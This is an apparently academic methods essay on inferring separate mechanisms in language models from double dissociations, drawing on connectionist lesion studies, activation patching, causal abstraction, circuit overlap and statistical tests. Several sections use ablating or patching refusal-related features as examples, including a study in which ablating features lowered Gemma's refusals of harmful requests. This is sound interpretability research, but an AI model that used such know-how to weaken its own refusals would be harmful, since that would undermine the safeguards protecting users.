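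Bullinaria also concedes that a crossover can occur in a fully distributed network. He trained networks with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, and varied how much more often the irregular items appeared. When they appeared about 30 times as often, the advantages of frequency and regularity roughly balanced. Light damage then destroyed mostly regular items, and heavy damage mostly irregular ones. Removing hidden units and removing connections had these effects at different rates, so certain amounts of each produced a crossover. Bullinaria notes that irregular words in real languages do tend to be frequent, because rare ones die out or become regular, so the balance may be less contrived than it seems.

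Language models are much larger than any of these networks, but the contributions of their parts are not always small. In Ahmad and colleagues' models, one or two neurons accounted for most of the effect on a true-or-false verdict. A researcher can estimate C for a component of a language model because each component adds its output to the residual stream.

A large C would not make a dissociation in a language model spurious. Crucial units in a small network are misleading when the network is used as a model of a brain, but a language model is itself the object of study. If it depends on one neuron, that dependence is part of its mechanism. However, removing the neuron may destroy a behaviour even if the neuron has no function specific to that behaviour.

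### The tails of a bell curve

In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (1998) studied how much the effects of equally severe lesions vary. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to form the plurals of 2,280 English nouns, 26 of them irregular, and the past tenses of 946 verbs, 122 of them irregular. They then lesioned one trained network in 1,065 different ways, each time removing a random 3% of its connections. They expressed every score as a percentage of the undamaged network's score.

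The scores for each kind of word formed a skewed bell curve. Most lesions did moderate harm, while a few did very little or a great deal. Scores for different kinds of word were only partly correlated, so some lesions spared irregular nouns and badly impaired regular verbs, and others did the reverse. Juola and Plunkett argue that these apparent double dissociations are just the tails of the distribution. They suggest that published patients may come from the tails too, because a neurologist sees many people with unremarkable symptoms and writes up the few striking cases.

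Small categories make the tails wider. The undamaged network got only 20 of the 26 irregular nouns right, so five more errors lowered its score on irregular nouns by 25%. Five more errors on regular nouns would have lowered its score on those by about 0.2%.

Davies reports a larger version of the experiment, published by Plunkett and Bandelow in 2006, with 13,720 lesions that each removed 1% of the connections. They counted performance as intact if it was at least 95% of the original level and as impaired if it was 50% or less. By this standard, 126 networks had intact regular verbs and impaired irregular ones, while one network showed the opposite. The probability that two networks picked at random form a double dissociation is therefore

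2 × (126/13,720) × (1/13,720) ≈ 1.3 in a million

This probability is tiny, but it does not apply to a researcher who searches for contrasting cases. At the same rates, 9,500 new lesions would give a 50% chance of finding the rarer deficit, and by then the more common one would have appeared dozens of times. The rate for the rarer deficit is very uncertain, though, because it is based on a single case.

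Researchers who screen a language model's components are also searching for contrasting cases. Suppose they ablate 10,000 sparse-autoencoder features, one at a time, and measure refusal on one set of prompts and factual accuracy on another. Every ablation truly lowers both rates by 6 points, but the particular prompts in each set make the measured drops vary independently around that value with a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between the two drops then has a standard deviation of 2√2, or about 2.8 points.

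Among 10,000 features, the largest difference in either direction will typically be about 11 points. So one feature will seem to lower refusal by about 11 points and accuracy by only 1, and another will seem to do the reverse. Together they look like a convincing crossover, even though all 10,000 features have the same effect.

The remedy is to test the chosen features on prompts that were not used to choose them. Here, each feature would lower both rates by about 6 points. Similarly, Han and colleagues used one task to choose neurons and other tasks to measure the effect of removing them.

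Significance tests on the original prompts are not an adequate substitute. Bullinaria and Chater looked for dissociations in untrained networks with random weights. Of 10,000 comparisons, 85 had a p-value below 0.0001, when only one would be expected by chance. This is probably because the test treated errors as independent, although the same weights produced all of them. Responses from one ablated language model also depend on shared weights.

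Retesting on held-out prompts removes extremes caused by sampling error, but not real ones. The differences between Juola and Plunkett's lesions were real, so testing the same words again would have given the same scores. Likewise, a few of the thousands of features in a language model may consistently affect refusal more than accuracy, simply because the mix of effects varies from feature to feature. It therefore helps to plot the effects of all the features. If the selective ones lie at the ends of a continuous spread, they are weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Two groups of selective features clearly detached from the rest would be stronger evidence.

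### Separable damage without separate units

A double dissociation sometimes reveals separate parts. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, give the example of broken limbs. People with a broken leg can throw but not run, while people with a broken throwing arm can run but not throw. But blisters can also produce a double dissociation, between two activities that use the same hand and arm. Blisters from too much javelin throwing may prevent throwing but hardly affect rope climbing, while blisters in slightly different places, from too much climbing, may do the reverse.

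Shallice's patients with blind spots at 9 and 15 degrees are a similar case, since the brain's map of the visual field is continuous. A language model might also represent the topics of harmful requests continuously. If ablating one direction stopped refusals about weapons and ablating another stopped refusals about drugs, the model could still be applying one decision process to both topics.

A double dissociation can lead researchers to infer the wrong parts even when a system is modular. Chater and Ganis analysed a circuit of seven logic gates that stores one of two letters, a or b. In a repetition task, the circuit outputs each letter as it arrives. In a rehearsal task, it keeps outputting one stored letter, whatever arrives next. Both tasks use the same gates to admit letters and the same loop to store them. Yet of the lesions they describe, 5 abolished only repetition, 9 only rehearsal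 and 16 both. The obvious but wrong inference from these results is that each task has its own module and that a shared component chooses between them.

The deficits differ because a gate can fail in more than one way. In this type of circuit, one gate switches the store to b and another switches it back to a. If the gate for a is stuck off, repetition fails because the output stays at b after the first b, but rehearsal still works if the store starts at a. If the gate for b is stuck on, repetition still works because the gate for a can override it, but the circuit can rehearse only b. The amount of damage alone therefore cannot predict the deficit, contrary to what the idea of a resource implies.

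Chater points out in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* that two systems can share nearly everything and still dissociate completely. One person may be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another the reverse, even though the same digestive system handles both foods. The difference may lie in a few chemical steps late in digestion.

Another of his examples complicates the advice to test whether both tasks need a part by removing it completely. People normally use their legs and dominant hand for both writing on a blackboard and picking fruit. Someone who injures that hand can no longer write but can pick fruit with the other one. If they injure their legs instead, they can write sitting down but cannot pick fruit. The double dissociation arises only because each task has a substitute for a different part.

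Self-repair by backup attention heads could produce the same pattern in a language model, which is another reason to hold suspected backups at their normal activations during an ablation.

### Inference to the best explanation

Davies accepts that these networks are counterexamples to any strict rule that a double dissociation implies separate modules, but he denies that neuropsychologists ever relied on such a rule. In his account, they were making an inference to the best explanation, which means they listed the plausible explanations and chose the one that was most probable and explained the most. The networks added to a list that had often been very short when theories were diagrams of boxes and arrows, because a diagram without separate boxes for the two tasks could not explain the dissociation.

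Davies uses Bayes' theorem to describe how a double dissociation (DD) affects the choice between a theory with two routes (T₂) and a theory with one (T₁):

P(T₂ | DD) / P(T₁ | DD) = [P(DD | T₂) / P(DD | T₁)] × [P(T₂) / P(T₁)]

For verbs, he takes the figure of 1.3 in a million as an estimate of P(DD | T₁). To estimate P(DD | T₂), he suggests damaging a network with one route trained on regular verbs and another on irregular ones. If that probability were 1 in 10,000, a double dissociation would multiply the odds in favour of two routes by about 77. But if other evidence had already made a single route 100 times more probable than two, a single route would still be slightly more probable after the double dissociation.

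The relative frequency of the two deficits is also evidence of whether a network has two routes. Plunkett and Bandelow's network lost irregular verbs alone over a hundred times as often as regular verbs alone, and they would expect a more even balance from a network with two routes. They also argue, and Davies agrees, that a double dissociation is stronger evidence when the two lesions do not overlap. Language model researchers can measure both frequency and overlap, since they know where every lesion is and can make as many as they like.

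The remaining explanations depend on the model and the experiment. In the study by Han and colleagues, the crossover rules out a single resource, and the separate test tasks make extremes due to chance unlikely. The areas of ability could still have separate mechanisms or use shared parts unequally. Removing more of the neurons that matter for one area could help distinguish these explanations. If the areas share parts and no backup takes over, larger removals should eventually harm the other areas more than removing the same number of random neurons does.

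## Tests that can support a shared mechanism

Ablation can show that two behaviours need the same part, but they may need it for different reasons. Transfer is a stronger test. The researcher copies an internal state from a run involving behaviour A, inserts it into one involving behaviour B, and checks whether B changes as expected if the two share a variable. Neuropsychologists cannot do this with patients, because they cannot record a brain's full state and reinstate part of it later.

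### Activation patching

Researchers call this kind of copying activation patching. It takes three steps:

1. Run the model on a source prompt and save the activation of one component, such as an attention head.
2. Run the model on a base prompt, but replace that component's activation with the saved one.
3. Let the later layers run as usual, and compare the response with the model's normal response to the base prompt.

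*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) calls the same operation an interchange intervention. The inserted activation is one the component produces on a real prompt, which avoids some of the problems with setting activations to zero, but it may still be inconsistent with the rest of the base run.

Suppose that swapping a component's state between a dangerous request and a harmless one switches the model between refusing and complying. The component might carry a general variable D, which is 1 whenever the model should decline, whether because of danger or ignorance. Or it might carry a narrower variable H, which is 1 only for dangerous requests. Another component would then signal ignorance, and the model would decline if either signal were present.

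To find out, the researcher takes as the base prompt a question about a made-up film, which the model normally says it cannot answer.

| Source of the inserted state | Prediction if the component carries D | Prediction if it carries H |
|---|---|---|
| harmless request that the model can answer | D falls to 0, so the model invents an answer | H stays at 0, so the model still abstains |
| dangerous request | D stays at 1, so the model still declines | H rises to 1, so the model still declines |

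The hypotheses predict different results only when the inserted state comes from the harmless request. The state from the dangerous request is a control, because it is just as foreign to the base run but neither hypothesis predicts that inserting it will make the model start answering. If the model invented an answer in this case too, the insertion would probably have disrupted its processing generally.

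Inserting the state from a dangerous request into an easy question would not distinguish the two hypotheses, because D and H would both rise to 1 and the model would decline under either one.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction makes such comparisons systematic. The researcher writes each hypothesis as a small algorithm, matches its variables to parts of the network, and makes the same swaps in the algorithm and the network. Geiger and colleagues measure the fit by interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the two give the same output.

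Suppose the researcher makes 100 insertions from each source in the table, and the model invents an answer after 80 of the insertions from harmless requests and 5 of those from dangerous ones. The hypothesis that the component carries D correctly predicts 80 + 95 of the 200 outcomes, or 87.5%. The hypothesis that it carries H correctly predicts 20 + 95, or 57.5%. Even the worse hypothesis gets more than half right, because both make the same prediction for the control, the insertions from dangerous requests. A hypothesis's score therefore means little without a rival's score for comparison.

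A network can answer every ordinary prompt correctly and still fail this test. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An algorithm could check each pair and then compare the two results. For a pentagon, a pentagon, a triangle and a square, the answer is "false" because only the first pair matches. Replacing the second pair's result with the result from a prompt where that pair matches changes the algorithm's answer to "true". If the network works the same way, copying the activations of the corresponding neurons from that prompt should change its answer too. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that passes this test for every possible swap.

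### Heads that matter but do not transfer

A component can be important to a behaviour without carrying anything that transfers to another prompt. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) studied attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using short problems about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times.

The attention heads that Qwen2.5-7B uses for clock times looked promising. When Quirke ablated five of them, the log-probability of the right answer fell by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of problem. A simple classifier could identify the kind of problem from the heads' activity. Quirke also ablated the most important head and then restored its normal activation while the model processed the prompt, which reversed 82% of the damage.

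Quirke then copied this head's state from a problem that required adding times into a matched problem that required subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the answer to the addition problem by 1.209, more than tripling its probability. But copying the state from another subtraction problem raised the same log-probability by 1.338, so the head was evidently carrying something about the prompt in general rather than which operation to perform.

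The other heads Quirke tested this way also failed. In Mistral-7B, for example, restoring one head repaired all the damage on date problems, but copying its state into a different problem changed the log-probability by only 0.001. The full set of controls covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type.

A failed transfer is only weak evidence that a component lacks the variable, because the rest of the prompt may override the inserted state. Quirke showed this with a vector known to represent a task. Adding it to Qwen raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task unspecified, but had no effect when the prompt specified the opposite task. The failed transfers all used prompts that specified a task, so Quirke does not conclude that the heads carry no operation.

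The invented example partly guards against this problem because the researcher already knows that swapping the component's state can override an explicit dangerous request. If the same swap had no effect on abstention, the prompt's resistance to the swap would be a less convincing explanation.

### Transferring whole circuits

Researchers can also test whether a circuit that suffices for one task also suffices for another. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that can still perform a task when the researcher corrupts the rest of the model. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared circuits for two groups of tasks. Formal tasks concern correct language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Functional tasks use language for something else, such as recalling a country's capital.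 Some neuroscientists think the human brain handles the two in separate regions.

For each task, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. They first measured how many connections the circuits had in common:

overlap = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in either circuit)

The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks, 0.11 between two functional tasks, and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. By this measure, there was hardly any sign that formal and functional tasks form separate groups.

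They then measured cross-task faithfulness, which is how well the circuit for one task performs another. The circuit ran on the normal prompt, such as "The keys on the cabinet". Every connection outside it received the activation from an altered prompt that called for a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet". The measure is

F = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

where m is the full model's score, m₀ its score when it runs entirely on the altered prompt, and m_C the score with only the circuit running normally. F is 1 if the circuit does as well as the full model and 0 if it contributes nothing.

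The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but transfer between the two groups had a median of only 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all the formal tasks fell into one cluster that contained no functional tasks.

The two measures give different results because overlap counts every connection equally, whereas faithfulness depends on how much each connection contributes. Suppose two circuits have 100 connections each and share 10. Their overlap is 10/190, or about 0.05, whatever those 10 connections do. Each circuit may perform the other's task quite well if the shared connections contribute most of the performance on both tasks, but neither will if they contribute very little.

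Faithfulness is therefore closer to the evidence needed to show a shared mechanism, but a circuit can score well on another task partly because it leaves out components that push the model away from the right answer. The scores were also low in absolute terms. A typical formal circuit recovered only about a ninth of the model's performance on another formal task, so the results suggest related mechanisms for formal tasks more than a single mechanism for all of them.

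Every circuit in the study also contained all of the model's feedforward parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined how far such common parts undermine claims about particular tasks. They ablated circuits for six tasks in five models and calculated

specificity gap = (drop on a task from ablating its own circuit) − (average drop on it from ablating other tasks' circuits)

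For circuits made of attention heads and whole feedforward blocks, ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much harm as ablating the task's own. The gap was only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points, depending on the method used to find the circuits. For circuits made of individual neurons, the gap was 29.4 or 26.8 points.

The larger components overlapped even between unrelated tasks, such as addition and school science questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Of these, 14 were feedforward blocks and three were attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which is not specific to any task. A shared component may therefore be one the model needs for every task.

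The choice of method can affect which components end up in a circuit more than the choice of task does. Circuits found by two methods for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while circuits found by one method for different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Overlap between refusal and hallucination heads is therefore weak evidence of a shared mechanism unless it is compared with the overlap for unrelated tasks, using the same method and kind of component.

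Neurons are more specific than larger components but less consistent across examples. The neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example, compared with 78% to 89% for larger components. Two sets of refusal prompts could therefore have rather different neuron circuits. Researchers could measure the overlap between two random halves of the refusal prompts to see how much overlap to expect from a single behaviour.

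### A positive case: beliefs, fictions and times

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) report a much more robust transfer in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*. They gave models prompts that describe a cup as one colour in reality and another in a painting, then mention the cup again at the end. Other prompts replaced the painting with a belief, a hypothetical situation or an earlier time. Formal theories of meaning treat these contexts differently, but the linguist Gilles Fauconnier saw them all as products of one mental operation.

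Steele and colleagues used a method called distributed alignment search. It finds a small group of directions, called a subspace, such that swapping only the part of the activation within it switches which colour the model names. They trained a subspace with eight dimensions on one kind of context and applied it unchanged to the others. To score the result, they calculated

transfer index = (rate on other kinds − random rate) / (rate on same kind − random rate)

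where each rate is the proportion of prompts on which the swap made the model name the colour from the alternative context.

| Model | Rate on same kind | Rate on other kinds | Transfer index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.00 | 0.81–0.85 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 1.00 | 0.79–0.84 | 0.71 |

Several results support the conclusion that the contexts share a mechanism. Random eight-dimensional subspaces had rates of only 0.28 to 0.38, so the size of the intervention does not explain the transfer. Steele and colleagues also decided in advance that an index of at least 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism. All three averages reached that threshold, although individual runs fell as low as 0.67 in Qwen and 0.66 in Falcon3. A subspace trained on the past also worked on prompts about the future, with rates of 0.81 to 0.90.

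Another control tested whether the inserted state only carried the name of a colour. Steele and colleagues took the state from a source prompt whose painting showed a different colour from the painting in the base prompt. The Qwen models then usually named the colour of the painting in the base prompt, and named the source prompt's colour in at most 13% of cases. The subspace must therefore have determined which context the models read from. This control used only paintings, so it is less direct evidence about transfer between different kinds of context.

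The transfer tests all involved a choice between reality and one alternative, so a general signal meaning "not reality" could produce the same results without distinguishing beliefs from paintings. To rule this out, researchers would need prompts that contain both a belief and a painting. Steele and colleagues leave open whether the subspaces would separate on such prompts.

They did separate in a related experiment on what someone believes now and used to believe. A subspace that selected the present belief had no effect on the past belief, and vice versa. But when Steele and colleagues intervened where the model stores the colour, a subspace trained on one belief also controlled the other, recovering at least 90% of its usual effect. So two behaviours can share one step and have separate versions of another. Refusal and abstention could be related this way, so a researcher should report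 which step a transfer test examined.

### What a successful transfer leaves open

A state may transfer because it carries very general information. Suppose the component in the invented example encodes how long the response should be. Declining usually takes a sentence or two, so a state from a request for a detailed answer might push the model to write more, and so to make up facts. The transfer would succeed even though the component does not control declining specifically. The researcher could check this by inserting the same states into prompts where the model never declines, such as requests for a story, and seeing whether the length changes.

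A transfer can also work through a shared output stage. In Qwen2.5-3B, Steele and colleagues intervened at layer 34 of 36, after the attention heads in layers 31 to 33 that contribute most to writing the colours into the output. The different contexts might therefore share only a late step in producing the answer. This explanation is less plausible for Falcon3, where they intervened at layer 13 of 22, before the corresponding heads in layers 19 to 21.

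Another of their experiments shows how to look beyond the output. The prompt gave a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen, a subspace trained to switch the model's reported colour always did so and never switched the person. A subspace trained to switch the person also always worked, but it switched the reported colour in 32% of cases. The separation was less clean in Falcon3, where the colour subspace also switched the person 49% of the time. For refusal and abstention, a researcher could similarly have the model sort prompts under two neutral names instead of responding to them.

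Finally, an inserted state may act through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Quirke cites a 2023 finding by Makelov and colleagues that swapping part of an activation can trigger a dormant pathway. Suppose that p and q are orthogonal unit directions. The component along p is 4 on the source prompt and 0 on the base prompt, but no later layer uses it. The component along q is 0 on every ordinary prompt, but the model would decline if it reached 2.

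Now the researcher swaps the component along the combined direction v = (p + q)/√2. It is 4/√2 on the source prompt and 0 on the base prompt, so the swap adds

(4/√2)v = 2p + 2q

to the base activation. The component along q rises to 2 and the model declines, although q plays no part in its ordinary refusals.

A search for the most effective subspace could easily find such a combination. In Qwen, swapping along the difference of means switched the colour no more often than swapping along a random direction (0.58 in both cases), while swapping a trained four-dimensional subspace switched it every time. Steele and colleagues conclude that the difference of means missed the real mechanism, but a dormant pathway could explain the same contrast. Such a pathway might work for every kind of context if it led directly to the output. The control with different colours rules out a pathway that only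 inserts the source prompt's colour.

Researchers can also check by copying the component's whole activation instead of only the part within the subspace. In the example with p and q, the activation along q would stay at 0, and the model would answer as usual. An effect that appears only when researchers swap just the subspace suggests a dormant pathway.

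## Designing and analysing a dissociation study of a language model

Before testing whether an internal state transfers between two behaviours, a researcher needs to know how much each intervention changes each behaviour. The simplest way to organise these results is a table with a row for each intervention and a column for each behaviour.

### The table of interventions and behaviours

*The Neuroscience Lens* calls such a table a dissociation matrix. Each cell records how far one intervention lowers one score. The diagonal cells show how each intervention affects its intended behaviour, and most papers report only these. The other cells show the effects on behaviours the intervention did not target.

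If every cell in a row shows a large drop, the intervention has probably damaged something that all the behaviours need. If every cell in a column shows a large drop, the guide suggests that the behaviour may depend on many parts of the network. The behaviour may also just be easy to disrupt, which is one reason to match the prompts for difficulty. Separate mechanisms would produce large drops only on the diagonal. DD2 requires comparisons between cells in the same column.

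The table also needs a row for the undisturbed model and rows for matched random interventions. Each intervention should be tested at several strengths, with one row for each, and the guide recommends at least five strengths for steering. Useful extra columns would record general capability, such as how well the model predicts ordinary text, and the model's responses to harmless requests and answerable questions. The results should come from prompts that the researcher has not used to find a direction or to choose a layer or strength.

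*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* reports results that form a small table of this kind. It compares two groups of 250 sparse-autoencoder features in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT. One group is more active on harmful requests, and the other on questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" The percentages are the share of responses that a keyword-based scorer counted as refusals.

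| Ablated features | Harmful requests | Questions about the model | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| harmful-request features | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| self-reference features | 95% | 35% | 0% |

Ablating random features gave the same results as ablating none. The keyword scores therefore show a crossover.

Only half of the crossover is convincing when a judging model rates each response's compliance from 0 to 5. Ablating the harmful-request features raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.85 points (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 1.50). Ablating the self-reference features raised compliance with questions about the model by only 0.20 points, and the interval included zero (−0.15 to 0.55). The judge still classed 90% of these responses as refusals or deflections, so the keyword score of 35% mostly reflects a change of wording. With at most 20 prompts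 in each cell, the study could also have missed a small real effect.

The results in the table also depend on the layer where features are ablated. At layer 31, ablating the harmful-request features raised compliance with both kinds of prompt by similar amounts (0.75 and 0.65 points).

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher ablates a direction for harmful requests (intervention A) and a direction for unanswerable questions (intervention B). The test set has 200 harmful requests, which the model should refuse, and 200 unanswerable questions, on which it should abstain.

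| Intervention | Correct refusals | Log-odds | Correct abstentions | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 190 | 2.94 | 160 | 1.39 |
| A | 90 | −0.20 | 150 | 1.10 |
| B | 180 | 2.20 | 70 | −0.62 |
| random | 185 | 2.51 | 152 | 1.15 |

For refusal after A, for example, the log-odds is log(90/110) = −0.20. The differences between A and B are

refusal: −0.20 − 2.20 = −2.40

abstention: 1.10 − (−0.62) = +1.72

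The signs are opposite, so this is a crossover. A's off-target effect was to lower the log-odds of abstention by 0.29, but the random intervention lowered them by 0.23, so general disturbance could explain most of that effect. B's off-target effect was to lower the log-odds of refusal by 0.75, compared with 0.43 for the random intervention, a difference of 0.32 that corresponds to only five prompts.

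*The Neuroscience Lens* recommends summarising each row by the ratio of intended to off-target effects, but such ratios can be unstable. A lowered refusal by 2.71 and abstention by 0.05 more than the random intervention did, a ratio of about 50. If the model had abstained on 149 questions instead of 150, the ratio would have been about 34. The difference between the two effects is the better summary because it would have changed only from 2.66 to 2.63.

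### Testing for a difference

A common mistake is to infer a dissociation because an intervention has a significant effect on one behaviour but not on another. Suppose a further intervention, C, lowers correct refusals from 190 to 178 and correct abstentions from 160 to 148. If we treat the scores before and after as separate samples, the fall in refusals is significant (p = 0.03) and the fall in abstentions is not (p = 0.15), even though both scores fell by 12. The p-values differ because a proportion near 95% varies less by chance than one near 80%. The falls do differ in log-odds (0.85 and 0.34), but not significantly (p = 0.27).

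The usual criteria for a dissociation in neuropsychology, a normal score on one task and an impaired score on the other, have the same weakness. The simulations in *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* show that healthy people often meet these criteria. They rarely met the stricter criteria by John Crawford and Paul Garthwaite, which also require an unusual difference between the two scores.

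To establish a crossover, a researcher should instead test A against B directly on each behaviour, as DD2 requires. These tests should be paired, because the model responds to the same prompts after each intervention. McNemar's test, for example, uses only the prompts whose outcomes differ between the two conditions, and checks whether changes in one direction outnumber those in the other by more than expected by chance.

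The totals alone are not enough for this test. In the worked example, B lowered correct refusals from 190 to 180. If the model stopped refusing 10 requests and its other decisions stayed the same, the p-value is 0.002. If it stopped refusing 20 requests and started refusing the 10 it had previously answered, the totals are the same but the p-value is 0.10. Papers should therefore publish the outcome for every prompt. The crossover between A and B holds however the individual prompts changed, because differences of 90 refusals and 80 abstentions are far too large to be chance.

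### How unusual is the difference?

A paired test shows whether a difference would probably recur with new prompts, but not whether a random intervention could have produced the same difference. Testing the latter requires more than one random intervention.

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when they compare one patient with a small group of other people. Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, describe the tests that Crawford and his colleagues developed for it. The simplest can be adapted to a language model by replacing the group of people with n random interventions:

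t = (y − m) / (s√((n + 1)/n))

Here y is the score after the chosen intervention, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores after the random ones. The researcher compares t to a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. A normal distribution would produce too many false positives, because small samples tend to underestimate the true variation.

Testing for a dissociation requires a comparison of two scores, and the result then depends on how closely the scores usually go together. If z₁ and z₂ are the two scores in standard deviations from their means, and r is the correlation between the behaviours, the size of the discrepancy is

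D = (z₁ − z₂) / √(2 − 2r)

*Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) shows how much the correlation between tasks matters. Among 157 patients, most with damage to the left half of the brain, scores for naming objects and naming actions had a correlation of 0.84. If the scores had been uncorrelated, about 79 patients would be expected to score above average on one task and below average on the other, but only 20 did. Nine or ten would be expected to score at least one standard deviation above average on one task and at least one below on the other, but none did.

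A small gap between two scores can be unusual if the scores are highly correlated. If scores are normally distributed, only 5% of cases have a gap larger than 1.96√(2 − 2r) standard deviations. This threshold is 1.1 for a correlation of 0.84 and 2.2 for a correlation of 0.35, the value Bates and colleagues found between repeating sentences and understanding them. A patient with two mildly low scores that don't fit the usual relationship can therefore be more unusual than a patient with two extremely low scores that fit it.

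The correlation also affects the interpretation of intervention C. Suppose that 20 random interventions leave an average of 185 correct refusals, with a standard deviation of 4, and 152 correct abstentions, with a standard deviation of 6. C left 178 and 148, which are 1.75 and 0.67 standard deviations below average. If the correlation is 0.6, D is −1.2, and the test that Rittmo and McIntosh recommend for small samples gives p = 0.27. If the correlation is 0.9, the same scores give D = −2.4 and p = 0.04.

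When nearly all healthy people score close to 100%, their scores vary too little to show how the tasks are related, so Bates and colleagues recommend estimating the correlation from a large group of patients instead. An undisturbed language model that always chooses the most probable token is an even worse reference, because its scores do not vary at all. The random interventions must be strong enough to lower both scores by varying amounts. The study should also use many prompts, because noisy scores make the correlation look weaker than it is.

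Researchers can collect a much larger reference group from models than from patients. Roll and colleagues, for instance, analysed 2,528 lesions. With so many, they do not need to assume a normal distribution. If k of N random interventions produce a discrepancy at least as large as the chosen intervention's, the p-value is (k + 1)/(N + 1). The smallest possible p-value is therefore 1/21, or about 0.05, with 20 random interventions, and 0.001 with 999.

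These methods become unreliable when the chosen intervention does far more damage than any in the reference group. Rittmo and McIntosh report that the test for small samples has a false-positive rate for discrepancies of nearly 35% when both scores are 8 standard deviations from average. Intervention A is about 24 standard deviations below average on refusal.

One solution is to compare A with two groups of random interventions. Those of the same size as A show whether its effect is specific to the chosen direction. Stronger ones, which damage the model about as much as A does, show whether A's effect on refusal is unusually large compared with its effect on abstention.

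### Lost discrimination or a greater willingness to comply

Intervention A could have lowered refusals in two ways. The model may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may still distinguish them but have become more likely to comply with both. Testing only harmful requests cannot separate these explanations, so the test set must also include harmless ones.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, provides a measure of each. Let H be the proportion of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the proportion of harmless requests that it refuses. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.95) = 1.64. Then

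discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

response bias: c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

A higher d′ means that the model better separates harmful requests from harmless ones. A higher c means that it refuses only when the evidence of harm is stronger. These formulas assume that the evidence is normally distributed, with equal variance, for both kinds of request.

The invented example now also includes 200 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as questions about how to kill a computer process. The undisturbed model wrongly refuses 60 of them. The table shows two possible outcomes after A, both with the same 90 correct refusals.

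| Condition | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no intervention | 190 | 60 | 2.17 | −0.56 |
| A, if harmless refusals fall | 90 | 2 | 2.20 | 1.23 |
| A, if harmless refusals do not change | 90 | 60 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

If refusals of harmless requests fall to 2, the model still tells the two kinds of request apart as well as before, and only its bias has changed. If they stay at 60, the model has lost most of its ability to tell them apart.

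The harmless requests must be difficult enough that the undisturbed model refuses some of them. In the Gemma study, it refused none, so ablation could not have lowered the refusal rate. This leaves it unclear whether ablation impaired the model's discrimination or made it more willing to comply. A rate of zero also makes d′ impossible to calculate without a correction.

The same analysis applies to abstention if the researcher adds answerable questions and sets F to the proportion of them on which the model abstains. A general tendency to comply would raise c for both refusal and abstention and leave both values of d′ roughly unchanged. In the worked example, A hardly affected abstention, so this is an unlikely explanation. But A might raise the threshold for refusing while B raises the threshold for abstaining. The crossover would then be evidence of two separately adjustable thresholds,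 but it would not show whether the model detects danger and ignorance by separate mechanisms.

### Equal-sized perturbations with unequal effects

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, report a crossover between two perturbations of exactly the same size. They changed either the length or the direction of the activation vectors in Pythia-410M. To move a vector x of length ‖x‖ by a distance δ, they either multiplied it by

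1 ± δ/‖x‖

or kept its length the same and rotated it in a random direction by the angle

θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖x‖²))

For a vector of length 20 and a distance of 5, this means multiplying by 0.75 or 1.25, or rotating by about 14 degrees. They perturbed every token at layers 8 to 15. They then measured the model's loss on ordinary sentences (its cross-entropy) and its accuracy at assigning a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to one whose verb does not agree with its subject. At a distance of 5, these were the results:

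| Perturbation | Increase in loss | Fall in agreement accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| rotation | 3.76 | 1.6 points |
| change of length | 0.70 | 20.4 points |

Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction and length have partly distinct roles in the computation. The crossover is evidence against a single resource, but it compares two ways of scoring the same kind of output, since both the loss and the accuracy come from the probabilities that the model assigns to text. Rotation raised the loss from 4.11 to 7.86, which means that the model assigned the correct next token about one fortieth of its previous probability, on a geometric average. Agreement accuracy could still stay high because it depends only on which of two similar sentences is more probable. If rotation makes both sentences less probable by the same factor, the loss rises and the accuracy does not change.

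One could test this explanation by calculating both scores on the same sentence pairs, along with the average difference in log-probability between the grammatical and ungrammatical versions. If the explanation is right, rotation should greatly reduce the probability of both sentences but have little effect on the difference.

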